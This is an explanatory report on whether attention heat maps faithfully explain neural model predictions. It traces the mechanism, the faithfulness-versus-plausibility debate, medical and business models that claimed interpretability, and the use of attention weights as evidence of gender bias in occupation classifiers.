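# Attention weights as explanations in industry and fairness research: claims, critiques and evidence

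## What attention weights are, and what it means to call them an explanation

Attention is a component of many neural networks, including those used for machine translation, image captioning and today's language models. A network with attention holds a list of vectors (rows of numbers), typically one for each word of a text, region of an image or entry in a patient's record. It gives each vector a non-negative attention weight, with the weights summing to 1, then multiplies each vector by its weight and adds the results. Because each position in the input has a weight, a programmer can colour the input by weight to make an attention heat map. From about 2015, researchers and companies presented these maps as explanations of what their models had done, and some fairness researchers used them as evidence of bias. From 2019, other researchers tested whether the coloured words drove the prediction,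 and their results cast doubt on many of the earlier claims.

### Scores, softmax and a weighted sum

The mechanism comes from machine translation. Earlier neural translators squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their quality dropped on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word instead, and had the network draw on all of them afresh for each word of the translation. A small sub-network compares the current state of the translation with each source vector and outputs a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network then takes the weighted sum:

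$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of position $j$, $\alpha_j$ its attention weight, $h_j$ its vector, and $c$ the weighted sum that the rest of the network uses. Training adjusts the scoring sub-network along with everything else to improve the translations, without labels for which words should score high.

A classifier that sorts film reviews into good and bad might score the words in "a dull film" as 2 for "dull", 1 for "film" and 0 for "a". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If each word's vector were a single number, say −3 for "dull", 1 for "film" and 0 for "a", the weighted sum would be about −1.8, and a final layer that treats negative numbers as bad reviews would output "bad". The heat map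 would show "dull" in dark red, "film" in pale pink and "a" in almost white.

The colours show each word's share of a single total. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would produce exactly the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the text were "a dull slow film" and "slow" also had a score of 2, the weight of "dull" would fall from 0.67 to 0.40 although its score stayed the same.

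Bahdanau and colleagues drew their weights as a greyscale grid, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and cells running from black for 0 to white for 1. The bright cells mostly followed the diagonal, but their order reversed where French reverses the English word order, as in "zone économique européenne" for "European Economic Area". A reader who knows French could check these alignments, but can't check a classifier's heat map in the same way, because there is no reference for which words should decide whether a review is positive.

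### One weight per word, or a table for every head

Most of the argument about attention as explanation concerned a simpler design than the translator. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe it in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the typical model is a text classifier with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The recurrent network, usually an LSTM, processes the text word by word and carries a state forward; a bidirectional one does this from both ends. It leaves one hidden state per word. The attention layer scores each hidden state with

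$$e_j = v \cdot \tanh(A h_j + B q)$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, and $v$, $A$ and $B$ hold numbers learned in training. In translation the query $q$ is the current state of the output sentence. A classifier with one input text has no such thing, so its designers either learn a fixed $q$ or leave the term out. Softmax and the weighted sum follow as before, and the sum goes to a final layer that outputs the class. The result is one weight per word. For the film reviews that Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that means 179 weights for a review of average length. For their hospital discharge summaries it means around 2,000.

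The transformer does away with the recurrent network and stacks attention layers on one another. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, every position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update one position, the network multiplies its query with the key of each position it may draw on (a dot product), which yields the scores, and uses the softmax of those scores to weight the values. For all positions together:

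$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing so large that the training signal nearly vanishes. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned parameters. For a ten-word sentence, each head produces a ten-by-ten table of weights, with a row for each word being updated and a column for each word it draws on.

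Large models produce many of these tables. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counted 384 per input for BERT-Large, a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads, and built a viewer that shows them as thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the open model Llama-3.1-70B as having 80 layers of 64 heads, which gives 5,120 tables. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), those tables hold about 2.6 billion weights, because each token draws on itself and every token before it.

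So "the attention weight of this word" has a definite meaning in the recurrent classifier, but in a transformer it has one only after someone picks a layer, a head and a row, or a rule for averaging over them. Different choices give different heat maps of the same prediction. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of explanation methods, covers displays of individual heads and displays of the whole model at once.

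Some recent models do not have a table of attention weights in every layer. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 publicly documented language model releases, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 were hybrids of different mechanisms. Some of these hybrids alternate between attention over the full text and attention over a nearby window, which still produces weights. Others replace much of their attention with layers that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state, from which the network can no longer retrieve single tokens directly. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from July 2026, has 69 such layers out of 93, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which leaves 24 with attention weights to display.

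### What the weights are weights of

In both recurrent models and transformers, attention weights usually apply to internal representations, which are vectors the network has already computed from a word and its surroundings. Bahdanau and colleagues state that each of their source vectors carries information about the entire sentence, with most emphasis on the words around its own. In "a dull film", the hidden state at "film" may already contain the fact that the film is dull. If the attention layer then puts most of its weight there, the heat map will highlight "film", and a reader may think the classifier was responding to that word rather than to "dull". Later layers of a transformer have the same problem because each works on the output of the layer below, where information from different positions has already mixed. The first layer is the exception, since its input vectors still represent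 single tokens and their positions in the text.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, accept that attention is interpretable in the sense that its weights show exactly how much each intermediate representation counted in a weighted sum. It does not follow that the weights show how much each word counted.

Calling attention weights an explanation usually means claiming that the input words with the largest weights led to the model's output. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) states the assumption behind this claim, which is that the weight at each position faithfully measures how important the input word there was to the classifier's decision. A more modest claim is that the weights show one intermediate step of the computation. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat this as partial transparency, and it is true by construction for any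 model with attention. Writers have not always kept the two claims apart. The survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes the core idea of attention as a set of weights with higher values for "more relevant elements", which builds the disputed causal claim into the definition. Bastings and Filippova found that papers often left the purpose of an attention-based explanation unclear, and that the purpose, once inferred, was mostly to find the input words that mattered most for the prediction. This report is about the causal claim.

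### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a system with an extra component, trained on justifications written by humans, that writes a sentence of justification next to each prediction. The sentences will sound right because the training rewarded sounding like a human justification, but nothing ties them to the computation behind the prediction. For the reverse case, Madsen and colleagues mention an automated hiring filter that rejected applicants for a clerk's job who did not mention floor-buffing, a way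 of cleaning floors. A faithful explanation of such a rejection would correctly name floor-buffing, even though most people would find that explanation absurd.

This matters for heat maps because people usually judge them by looking at them. A reader who sees "dull" in dark red trusts the map because they agree that "dull" is why the review is bad. Comparing the map with their own reasons tests its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with an explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust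 the maps that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though every map gave a false account of the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more, and these claims can be tested. If the top-ranked words mattered, erasing them should change the prediction. This erasure test assumes that words contribute more or less independently, which can fail in a phrase like "not bad", where "not" changes the effect of "bad". They also warn against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs.

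Wiegreffe and Pinter point to authors who define explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, similar to how people rationalise their own past actions. Such an explanation does not have to be faithful. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that quite different weights can often leave a recurrent model's prediction nearly unchanged. This is a serious objection to using attention as an explanation if explanations must be faithful, but not if they only need to be plausible. However, a heat map that is only plausible gives no grounds for believing anything about the model.

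### Feature attribution

Attention is one of several ways to get a score for each word. Feature attribution methods start from the prediction and score each input by its contribution to it, and three of them recur throughout the literature on attention:

- Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. A common variant multiplies this gradient by the input itself, to separate what the model is sensitive to from what made a difference in the case at hand.
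- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with words deleted, and fits a simple model to the network's outputs on them. The coefficients of the simple model are the scores.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. The score of an input is its average effect on the output as it joins different combinations of the other inputs.

Bastings and Filippova stress that attribution methods typically account for the whole path from the input words to the prediction, whereas an attention weight belongs to one point along that path. Obtaining attention weights takes less computation, though not much less. The weights are available once the model has run, a gradient requires one additional backward pass, and erasing each of *n* words in turn takes *n* + 1 runs. Attribution scores are not a gold standard, however. Madsen and colleagues list a series of critiques of their faithfulness,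 and methods described as faithful often give conflicting results.

### Three uses, three standards of proof

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. A developer looking for ideas needs the least faithfulness. If a heat map highlights the name of a hospital in a patient's record, the developer can delete the name, run the model again and see whether the output changes. A false lead wastes an afternoon. Madsen and colleagues make a similar allowance for drug discovery, where laboratory experiments check the hypotheses that explanations suggest. Bastings and Filippova are stricter and call faithfulness a key concern for developers, because developers want to understand and repair the model. The two positions are compatible as long as the developer runs the check. A developer who reports that the model "uses the hospital name" without running it is presenting an untested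 hypothesis as a finding.

Someone refused a loan cannot rerun the model to check the explanation they are given. An explanation offered to justify the refusal has to be true of that decision, and a method that is right for most applicants may still be wrong for this one. A plausible explanation is dangerous here because it leaves the applicant with no reason to ask further. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model works. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

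An auditor needs stronger evidence than a developer does. The auditor must judge whether a model meets a rule, such as not relying on gender, and that often means showing that the model does not do something. Small weights on "she" and "husband" would support that conclusion only if a small weight guaranteed a small influence, for every word that could serve as a proxy for gender and across the whole range of inputs. A developer would like to know whether large weights tend to fall on influential words, but showing that they do does not establish this guarantee. The company that supplies the model may also have an interest in the result, so the evidence has to hold up even if someone tries to produce an attention map that makes the model appear to comply.

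### Why fairness researchers wanted explanations

Much of the demand for these last two kinds of explanation came from the field around FAT*, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which first met in New York in 2018 and is now called FAccT. The conference brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who study automated decisions about people in areas such as credit, hiring and criminal justice.

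The basic tool of fairness research is the fairness metric, which compares a model's results across groups, for example its error rates for men and for women. Computing one requires knowing who belongs to which group. Madsen and colleagues note that the law in much of the world restricts the collection and use of such data, and that practitioners often cannot obtain it. An explanation can reveal signs of possible bias without this data, for example by showing that the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" weighed heavily in a hiring recommendation. The explanation must be faithful, however, because an unfaithful one could flag a word that had no influence on the recommendation or miss one that did.

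Metrics also cover only the attributes that someone thought to measure. Madsen and colleagues cite a hospital that needed workers to type patient data into a computer and accepted only candidates with computer programming experience. Programming experience is not on any list of protected attributes, so an analyst would have to discover the pattern through an explanation or an investigation before using a metric to count the applicants it had excluded.

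## What applied papers and companies claimed for attention

The earliest displays of attention weights came with a claim that readers could check. Bahdanau and colleagues offered theirs as "an intuitive way to inspect" how the words of a translation line up with those of the source sentence. They printed four grids, one for an arbitrary sentence and three for sentences drawn at random from the test set (among those with 10 to 20 words, all in the model's vocabulary). Three random draws are a small sample, but they give some protection against cherry-picking, and most later papers did less.

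One of the random sentences contains "the man", which the model translated as "l'homme". French has several words for "the", and the choice depends on the noun. The attention weights for "l'" fell on both "the" and "man", which makes linguistic sense.

Bahdanau and colleagues define the weight as reflecting the importance of an annotation, their name for the vector at one position, as distinct from the word there. But when they interpret the grids, they write that the weights show "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important". This shift from vectors to positions in the sentence did little harm in translation, but later authors made it in tasks where readers could not check the result.

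*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied attention to image captioning. Its model divides a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and computes a vector for each cell. An LSTM then writes the caption one word at a time, using a new set of 196 attention weights, one per cell, for each word. To make a heat map, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid of weights sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photograph. They note that the areas of the photograph feeding neighbouring cells overlap heavily, so a bright patch marks a region less precisely than it seems to.

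Xu and colleagues wrote that the attention maps "add an extra layer of interpretability" and "correspond very strongly with human intuition". They also intended the maps to help people study the model's errors by giving "an intuition as to why those mistakes were made". Their evidence for these claims was a gallery of example images, some with wrong captions. For one photograph, one version of the model produced a caption saying that a woman was holding a donut, and another produced one saying that she was holding a clock. A bright patch over the object in her hand could show which part of the image led to the word "clock", but not why the network identified the object as a clock.

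The maps also depended on how Xu and colleagues set up the training. They added a penalty that pushed the model to spread its weight over the whole picture in the course of a caption, and an extra number that scales the weighted sum up or down at each word. They noticed that the weights put more emphasis on objects when the model used this number. Some of the agreement with human intuition therefore came from these design decisions. The paper measured caption quality, and the model reached the best published scores on three datasets.

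### From aligning words to explaining decisions

A classifier produces a single label, so there are no output words to align with the input. One widely copied design was the hierarchical attention network of Yang and colleagues (2016), which weights the words within each sentence and then the sentences within the document. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, name it as one of the two closest predecessors of their own model. A heat map of attention weights had shown which source word a translated word came from, but for a classifier it was supposed to show the reason for a decision.

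The survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* reprints a typical example of a model rating a hotel from a guest's review. The review appears three times, coloured differently for location, cleanliness and service. Bold type marks the human rationales, such as "bed was clean and so was bathroom" for cleanliness. The layout lets readers compare the colours with the bold type, which is a test of plausibility.

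Most papers did not run even that test systematically. Mullenbach and colleagues observe that earlier work using attention to highlight important text had not asked people to evaluate the highlights. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of ways to study language models, treats human evaluations of visualisations as exceptions. It lists two for attention, one on models of conversation and one by Mullenbach and colleagues.

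### RETAIN: an attention model designed to be read

The most ambitious claims came from medicine. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN* to predict heart failure from patients' past visits in a way that physicians could follow. A recurrent network blends the visits together as it processes them, so RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to produce the attention weights. The vectors in the weighted sum come straight from the codes recorded at each visit.

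The model works as follows:

1. Every medical code (a diagnosis, drug or procedure) has a learned vector $w_k$. The vector of a visit, $v_j$, is the sum of the vectors of its codes.
2. One recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each visit an attention weight $\alpha_j$, with softmax as usual.
3. A second recurrent network, also reading backwards, gives each visit a list of numbers $\beta_j$ between −1 and 1, one for each entry of the visit's vector.
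4. The model multiplies each visit's vector by both sets of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum to a final linear layer $W$.

Because everything after the weights is linear up to the last step, the score splits exactly into one contribution per code and visit:

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j), \qquad \omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot w_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

Here $c$ is the weighted sum, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if code $k$ appears at visit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\omega_{j,k}$ is that code's contribution. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, a contribution can be negative. Choi and colleagues warn against reading $\alpha$ by itself, because it shows a user "which visit is influential in prediction but not why".

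RETAIN's contributions are an exact breakdown of the score it produced, but they only approximate how the score would change if the record were different. Choi and colleagues calculate them with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ held fixed, although both depend on the codes. Suppose every vector is a single number and $W$ is 1. A patient has a skin disorder ($w = 0.1$) at the first visit, and heart valve disease (1.5) and an irregular heartbeat (1.0) at the second. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.5 and 1, the contributions are 0.01, 1.2 and 0.8, for a total of 2.01. Deleting the irregular heartbeat would lower the score by 0.8 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same, but the recurrent networks would recalculate both from the changed record. If $\alpha$ became 0.4 and 0.6 and $\beta$ stayed the same, the new score would be 0.92, a drop of 1.09.

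Choi and colleagues claimed that their attention model, RETAIN, offered "ease of interpretability comparable to traditional models". They had solid measurements of its accuracy, using past records from the US health system Sutter Health for 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who developed the disease above a random one who did not. RETAIN and a recurrent network without attention both reached 0.871, while logistic regression reached 0.790.

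Choi and colleagues tested interpretability on one patient, chosen from the test set, who had skin complaints for some time and then several heart conditions. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction and the heart codes a lot, "as expected". They also altered the patient's record in two ways. Reversing the order of the visits cut the predicted risk from 24.7 to 9.0 percent, which shows that the model uses the order. When they added two heart drugs, the drugs had negative contributions and the risk fell to 21.7 percent. This second experiment checks the explanation itself, though only for two drugs in one patient, because the sign of the contributions matched the change in the output.

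Choi and colleagues then wrote that the result suggests proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it shows only how the model responds to drug codes. Determining whether the drugs protect patients would require clinical evidence.

### Google's hospital model and CAML

Google's much larger study, *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018), trained models on 216,221 hospital stays at two US academic medical centres. The models used everything in the records, including free-text notes, which one of the centres supplied. Their predictions of in-hospital death, made 24 hours after admission, had an AUC of 0.95 at one centre and 0.93 at the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a conventional 28-factor risk score.

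Rajkomar and colleagues intended the explanation for clinicians, who they noted have long distrusted neural networks as opaque. They said that showing what the model "looked at" would let a clinician "determine if a prediction was based on credible facts". Their example was a woman with metastatic breast cancer. The model put her risk of death at 19.9 percent, the conventional score put it at 9.3 percent, and she died ten days later. From 175,639 items in her record, the display picked out fluid and infection around the lungs, antibiotics, a nursing score for the risk of pressure ulcers, and "pleurx", the brand name of a chest tube.

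The display comes from different models than the accuracy figures do. The accuracy figures belong to an ensemble, which combines the outputs of three kinds of network, only one of them based on attention. For the display, Rajkomar and colleagues trained separate attention models on each type of data, such as notes or nursing charts. They explain that the same fact often appears in several places, for instance when a note mentions a drug that is also in the medication orders, and that training on separate data types is a common way to handle this. Even a display that perfectly reflected those models would not explain the ensemble's predictions, so a clinician could not use it to judge whether the ensemble relied on credible facts.

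Rajkomar and colleagues called the case study a "proof-of-concept" and asked for further research on whether the method applies to all predictions, how it affects clinicians' thinking and whether it is useful in the clinic. They also noted that the study was retrospective and wanted prospective trials before anyone assumed that accurate predictions improve care.

CAML, a model by Mullenbach and colleagues, does a more routine job. Hospitals assign standard diagnosis and procedure codes to every stay, for billing and other purposes, and human coders find them by reading the notes. CAML reads a discharge summary and proposes codes from a list of about 8,900. Mullenbach and colleagues had in mind a decision-support tool that would show users a fixed number of suggested codes to review, each with the passage that led to it.

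A convolutional layer first computes a vector $h_n$ at each position from a window of ten neighbouring words. Each code $\ell$ has its own learned query $u_\ell$, and the score of a position is the dot product $h_n \cdot u_\ell$. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and a final layer turns the weighted sum of the vectors into a probability for code $\ell$. Each document therefore has a separate attention map for every code, and a user who doubts the code for an aneurysm can ask for the text weighted most heavily for that code. Because $h_n$ depends on only ten words, a large weight points to a short stretch of text. The weight does not show which of the ten words mattered, or whether the stretch raised the probability of the code, since the final layer may treat a heavily weighted vector as evidence against it.

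Mullenbach and colleagues described the passages with the highest attention weights as those "most influential in the prediction of each label", which is a causal claim. They supported it with a measurement, which the earlier medical papers lacked. A physician rated explanations for 100 predicted codes, judging whether each passage adequately explained the presence of the code. Someone could judge that without knowing anything about the model, so the ratings measured plausibility, and the claim about influence was not tested.

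### TabNet and the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Researchers at Google Cloud AI applied the idea to tables and time series, the data that businesses mostly have. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) presents a model for tables that processes each row (a customer, say) in several steps. At every step, the model computes a mask, a set of non-negative weights over the columns that sum to 1, and multiplies the columns by it. It uses sparsemax instead of softmax, so a weight can be exactly zero. A further term makes the model less likely to reuse a column at later steps. To summarise a prediction, Arık and Pfister add up the masks, weighting each by the size of its step's output.

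Arık and Pfister claimed that this yields "interpretable feature attributions plus insights into its global behavior". The zero weights justify part of the claim, because a column with zero weight passes no value into that step. It may still have affected the step indirectly, since the model computes each mask from what it processed before. The non-zero weights support the claim less well. Arık and Pfister state that a weight would equal the column's importance if the processing were linear, and that it is not. They propose their formula for combining the steps without deriving it.

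Arık and Pfister's evidence is nevertheless the most varied in this group of papers. They used artificial datasets in which only certain columns determine the answer, so the masks can be checked against the columns known to matter. In one dataset, column 11 decides whether the answer depends on columns 1 and 2 or on columns 3 to 6. The masks gave weight to column 11 and almost none to the columns that never matter. However, for the published pictures they trained on 10 million rows instead of 10,000 because that gave "sharper selection masks", so a company with 10,000 customers should expect blurrier ones.

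The true importance of each feature is harder to establish on real data. In one dataset of mushrooms, smell alone distinguishes edible from poisonous ones with over 98.5 percent accuracy. TabNet assigned smell 43 percent of the importance, while other explanation methods assigned it less than 30 percent. Arık and Pfister present this as evidence in favour of TabNet, but it shows only that the masks agree with what a person would expect from the data.

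They also compared importance rankings on US census records, where the task is to predict income. Part of their table reads:

| Column | Rank by SHAP | Rank by XGBoost | Rank by TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marital status | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Capital gain | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Relationship | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Education | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gender | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Capital loss | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Arık and Pfister call the TabNet and SHAP rankings consistent, but the rank correlation between them over all twelve columns works out at about 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Marital status comes second in one ranking and ninth in the other, which would matter to anyone checking a lending model. Even agreement would prove little, since XGBoost is a different kind of model and may use the columns differently. The low rank of gender is not reassuring either, because gender can often be guessed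 from the relationship column, as Arık and Pfister mention elsewhere in the paper, and that column ranks fifth.

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration between Oxford and Google Cloud AI, introduced a model that forecasts several steps ahead. Its intended users include retailers planning stock for a season and clinicians planning a treatment. Lim and colleagues argued that LIME and SHAP suit such data poorly because their usual forms ignore the order of events in time. As an alternative, they offered two sets of weights inside the model, one for the input variables and one for the past time steps.

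The paper contains a striking admission about ordinary transformers. Since each head multiplies its weights with its own value vectors, Lim and colleagues write, "attention weights alone would not be indicative of a particular feature's importance". A weight of 0.5 in one head and a weight of 0.5 in another apply to different vectors and cannot simply be averaged. Their remedy is to make all $H$ heads share the same values, so that the layer's output depends only on the average of the heads' weight tables $A_h$:

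$$\tilde{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h$$

They also used only one attention layer to make the model easier to explain. This produces a single table of weights that describes exactly what that layer does, but the table still falls short of explaining the forecast. The weights apply to vectors from an LSTM, which has already blended information from neighbouring days. The model also has connections that bypass the attention layer, so a past day with a small weight can still affect the forecast through the LSTM.

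Lim and colleagues averaged attention weights over whole datasets rather than showing single cases, which could have been cherry-picked. In grocery sales, the variables with large weights included the item number, the store number and past sales. In electricity use, the hour of the day had a larger weight than past consumption. The evidence offered for these findings is that they are sensible. The paper also reports that replacing the attention weights with a fixed table of learned numbers made the forecasts worse. This shows that attention helps the model forecast, but not whether the days with large weights determine a forecast.

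Later papers repeated the claim unchanged. *Interpretable mixture of experts for time series prediction* (2024) adopts the Temporal Fusion Transformer partly because it is "more interpretable" than black-box models, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes it as significantly more interpretable than a standard transformer. Both base the claim on the model's design.

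None of the medical or business models described here was in use when its authors published. Researchers tested RETAIN and the Google hospital model on past records, CAML on an open archive from one hospital's intensive care unit, and the two Google Cloud models on existing datasets. The papers are therefore evidence of what researchers, some of them at companies, believed attention could offer clinicians and businesses. They do not report any clinician or business relying on it, and they do not cover what companies now promise in product documentation.

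### Why the claim was attractive

A researcher with an attention model already had the weights and needed only a plotting script to turn them into a figure that required no training to read. Models with attention also performed better. In translation, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Of the eight codes that CAML was most confident about, 71 percent were correct, compared with 58 percent for a similar network without attention. Choi and colleagues opened their paper with the common belief that medicine has to give up accuracy to get interpretability, but attention seemed to offer both.

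The good results made the heat maps seem more credible than was justified. An accuracy score shows that a weighted sum is a useful component, but the score would be just as high if the large weights fell on words that no one would call the reason for the prediction.

The vocabulary also made it easier to treat attention weights as explanations. Xu and colleagues described a model that learns to "fix its gaze" on objects, and Choi and colleagues described one that "mimics physician practice" by reading the patient's record in reverse chronological order. When a doctor looks at a test result before making a diagnosis, people naturally assume that the result influenced it. The word "attention" encourages the same assumption about a set of coefficients.

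### An early warning and a common practice

In June 2016, two months before RETAIN and before most of these papers appeared, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the task of interpretation was "underspecified". Authors wanted interpretability for different and sometimes incompatible reasons, he wrote, and many "proclaim interpretability axiomatically, absent further explanation". He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations made after the fact. Attention weights are easy to confuse on this point because they are a working part of the model, so they seem transparent, but authors used them to justify individual predictions.

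Lipton also questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. This matters for the claim that RETAIN is as easy to interpret as traditional models. RETAIN's contributions do resemble the terms of a logistic regression, but its coefficients change from patient to patient. The resemblance also does not establish much if nobody has shown that clinicians can use the terms of a logistic regression correctly.

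The practice spread regardless. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a critical paper that Lipton co-wrote, quotes the 2019 version of the survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* as stating that "weight visualization is now common practice". The works it lists as claiming that attention helps to interpret predictions include the captioning paper, RETAIN and a study of gender bias in predicting people's occupations. The survey's published version, accepted in August 2020, is more cautious. It still recommends attention as a partial key to a network's behaviour, but adds that it "cannot be considered a reliable means of explanation".

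## How fairness researchers used attention as evidence of bias

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a FAT* paper by researchers from two universities, Microsoft Research and LinkedIn, is a study of occupation classifiers. Recruiters often have to work out a candidate's occupation from the candidate's own website, and a classifier could do this for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues first measured whether such a classifier makes different errors for men and women, then used attention weights to look for the cause.

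### Errors that follow the gender balance of a job

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 biographies across 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They cut each biography's first sentence, which names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, so the dataset contains only men and women, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

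They represented the text in three ways:

- A bag of words records which words appear in the biography. A logistic regression then has one coefficient per word for each occupation.
- Word embeddings turn each word into a vector. The average of these vectors goes into a logistic regression.
- A recurrent network (a bidirectional GRU) reads the biography, and a single attention layer gives each word one weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues wanted a relatively simple network that "would be easy to interpret".

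They trained each classifier twice, once on the full text and once on text "scrubbed" of explicit gender words (first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs").

Their measure of bias is the gap in true positive rates. For an occupation $y$, it is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, minus the same share for men:

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{woman}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{man}, Y=y)$$

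With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6 percent of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter using it would see a smaller share of women than the data contained. The same pattern held across occupations, with a correlation between the gender gap in recognition and the share of women in an occupation of 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the embeddings and 0.82 for the attention model.

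De-Arteaga and colleagues then ran a swap test, in which they removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gender words such as "she" and "he", and changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5 percent of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2 percent with the embeddings and 4.6 percent with the attention model, or about 4,600 of the 99,335 test biographies. Since only the names and gender words differed, those words must have caused the changes. The test does not show what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, because such a person might have written a different biography.

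Scrubbing reduced the gaps and left accuracy roughly the same, but large gaps remained for some occupations. The correlation with the share of women fell only to 0.74 for the attention model. The scrubbed text also still contained information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a bag-of-words classifier guessed gender correctly 65.5 percent of the time and an attention model 68.2 percent, where chance is 50 percent. These results don't show whether the occupation classifier used that information, so De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the attention weights.

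### Looking for proxies in the weights

Their analysis had four steps:

1. They trained an attention model to predict gender from scrubbed biographies.
2. They added up the attention weights that each word received over all the test biographies. The words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the largest totals, and they called these words proxy candidates.
3. They took the occupation classifiers trained with and without explicit gender words, and plotted histograms of each candidate's attention weights for every occupation.
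4. They compared the two sets of histograms. A big difference meant that the word was "likely a proxy".

In all 28 occupations, the attention weights for "women" were larger without explicit gender words. The weights for "husband" and "wife" also rose, but by less. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier uses proxies for gender when the explicit words are missing.

The analysis rests on an explicit premise: "The attention weights indicate which tokens are most predictive." In the example given, a biography of Bill Gates, "software" and "architect" have very large weights and the model predicts "software engineer". The example is plausible, but it does not test the premise. The weights apply to the states of a recurrent network, so a large weight at "women" may partly reflect the words around it.

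Adding up weights creates another problem, because the total depends on how common a word is. A word that appears 1,000 times with an average weight of 0.05 has a total of 50. A word that appears 20 times with an average weight of 0.5 has a total of only 10, although its average weight is ten times as high. The ranking therefore favours frequent words over rare ones that may reveal gender more reliably.

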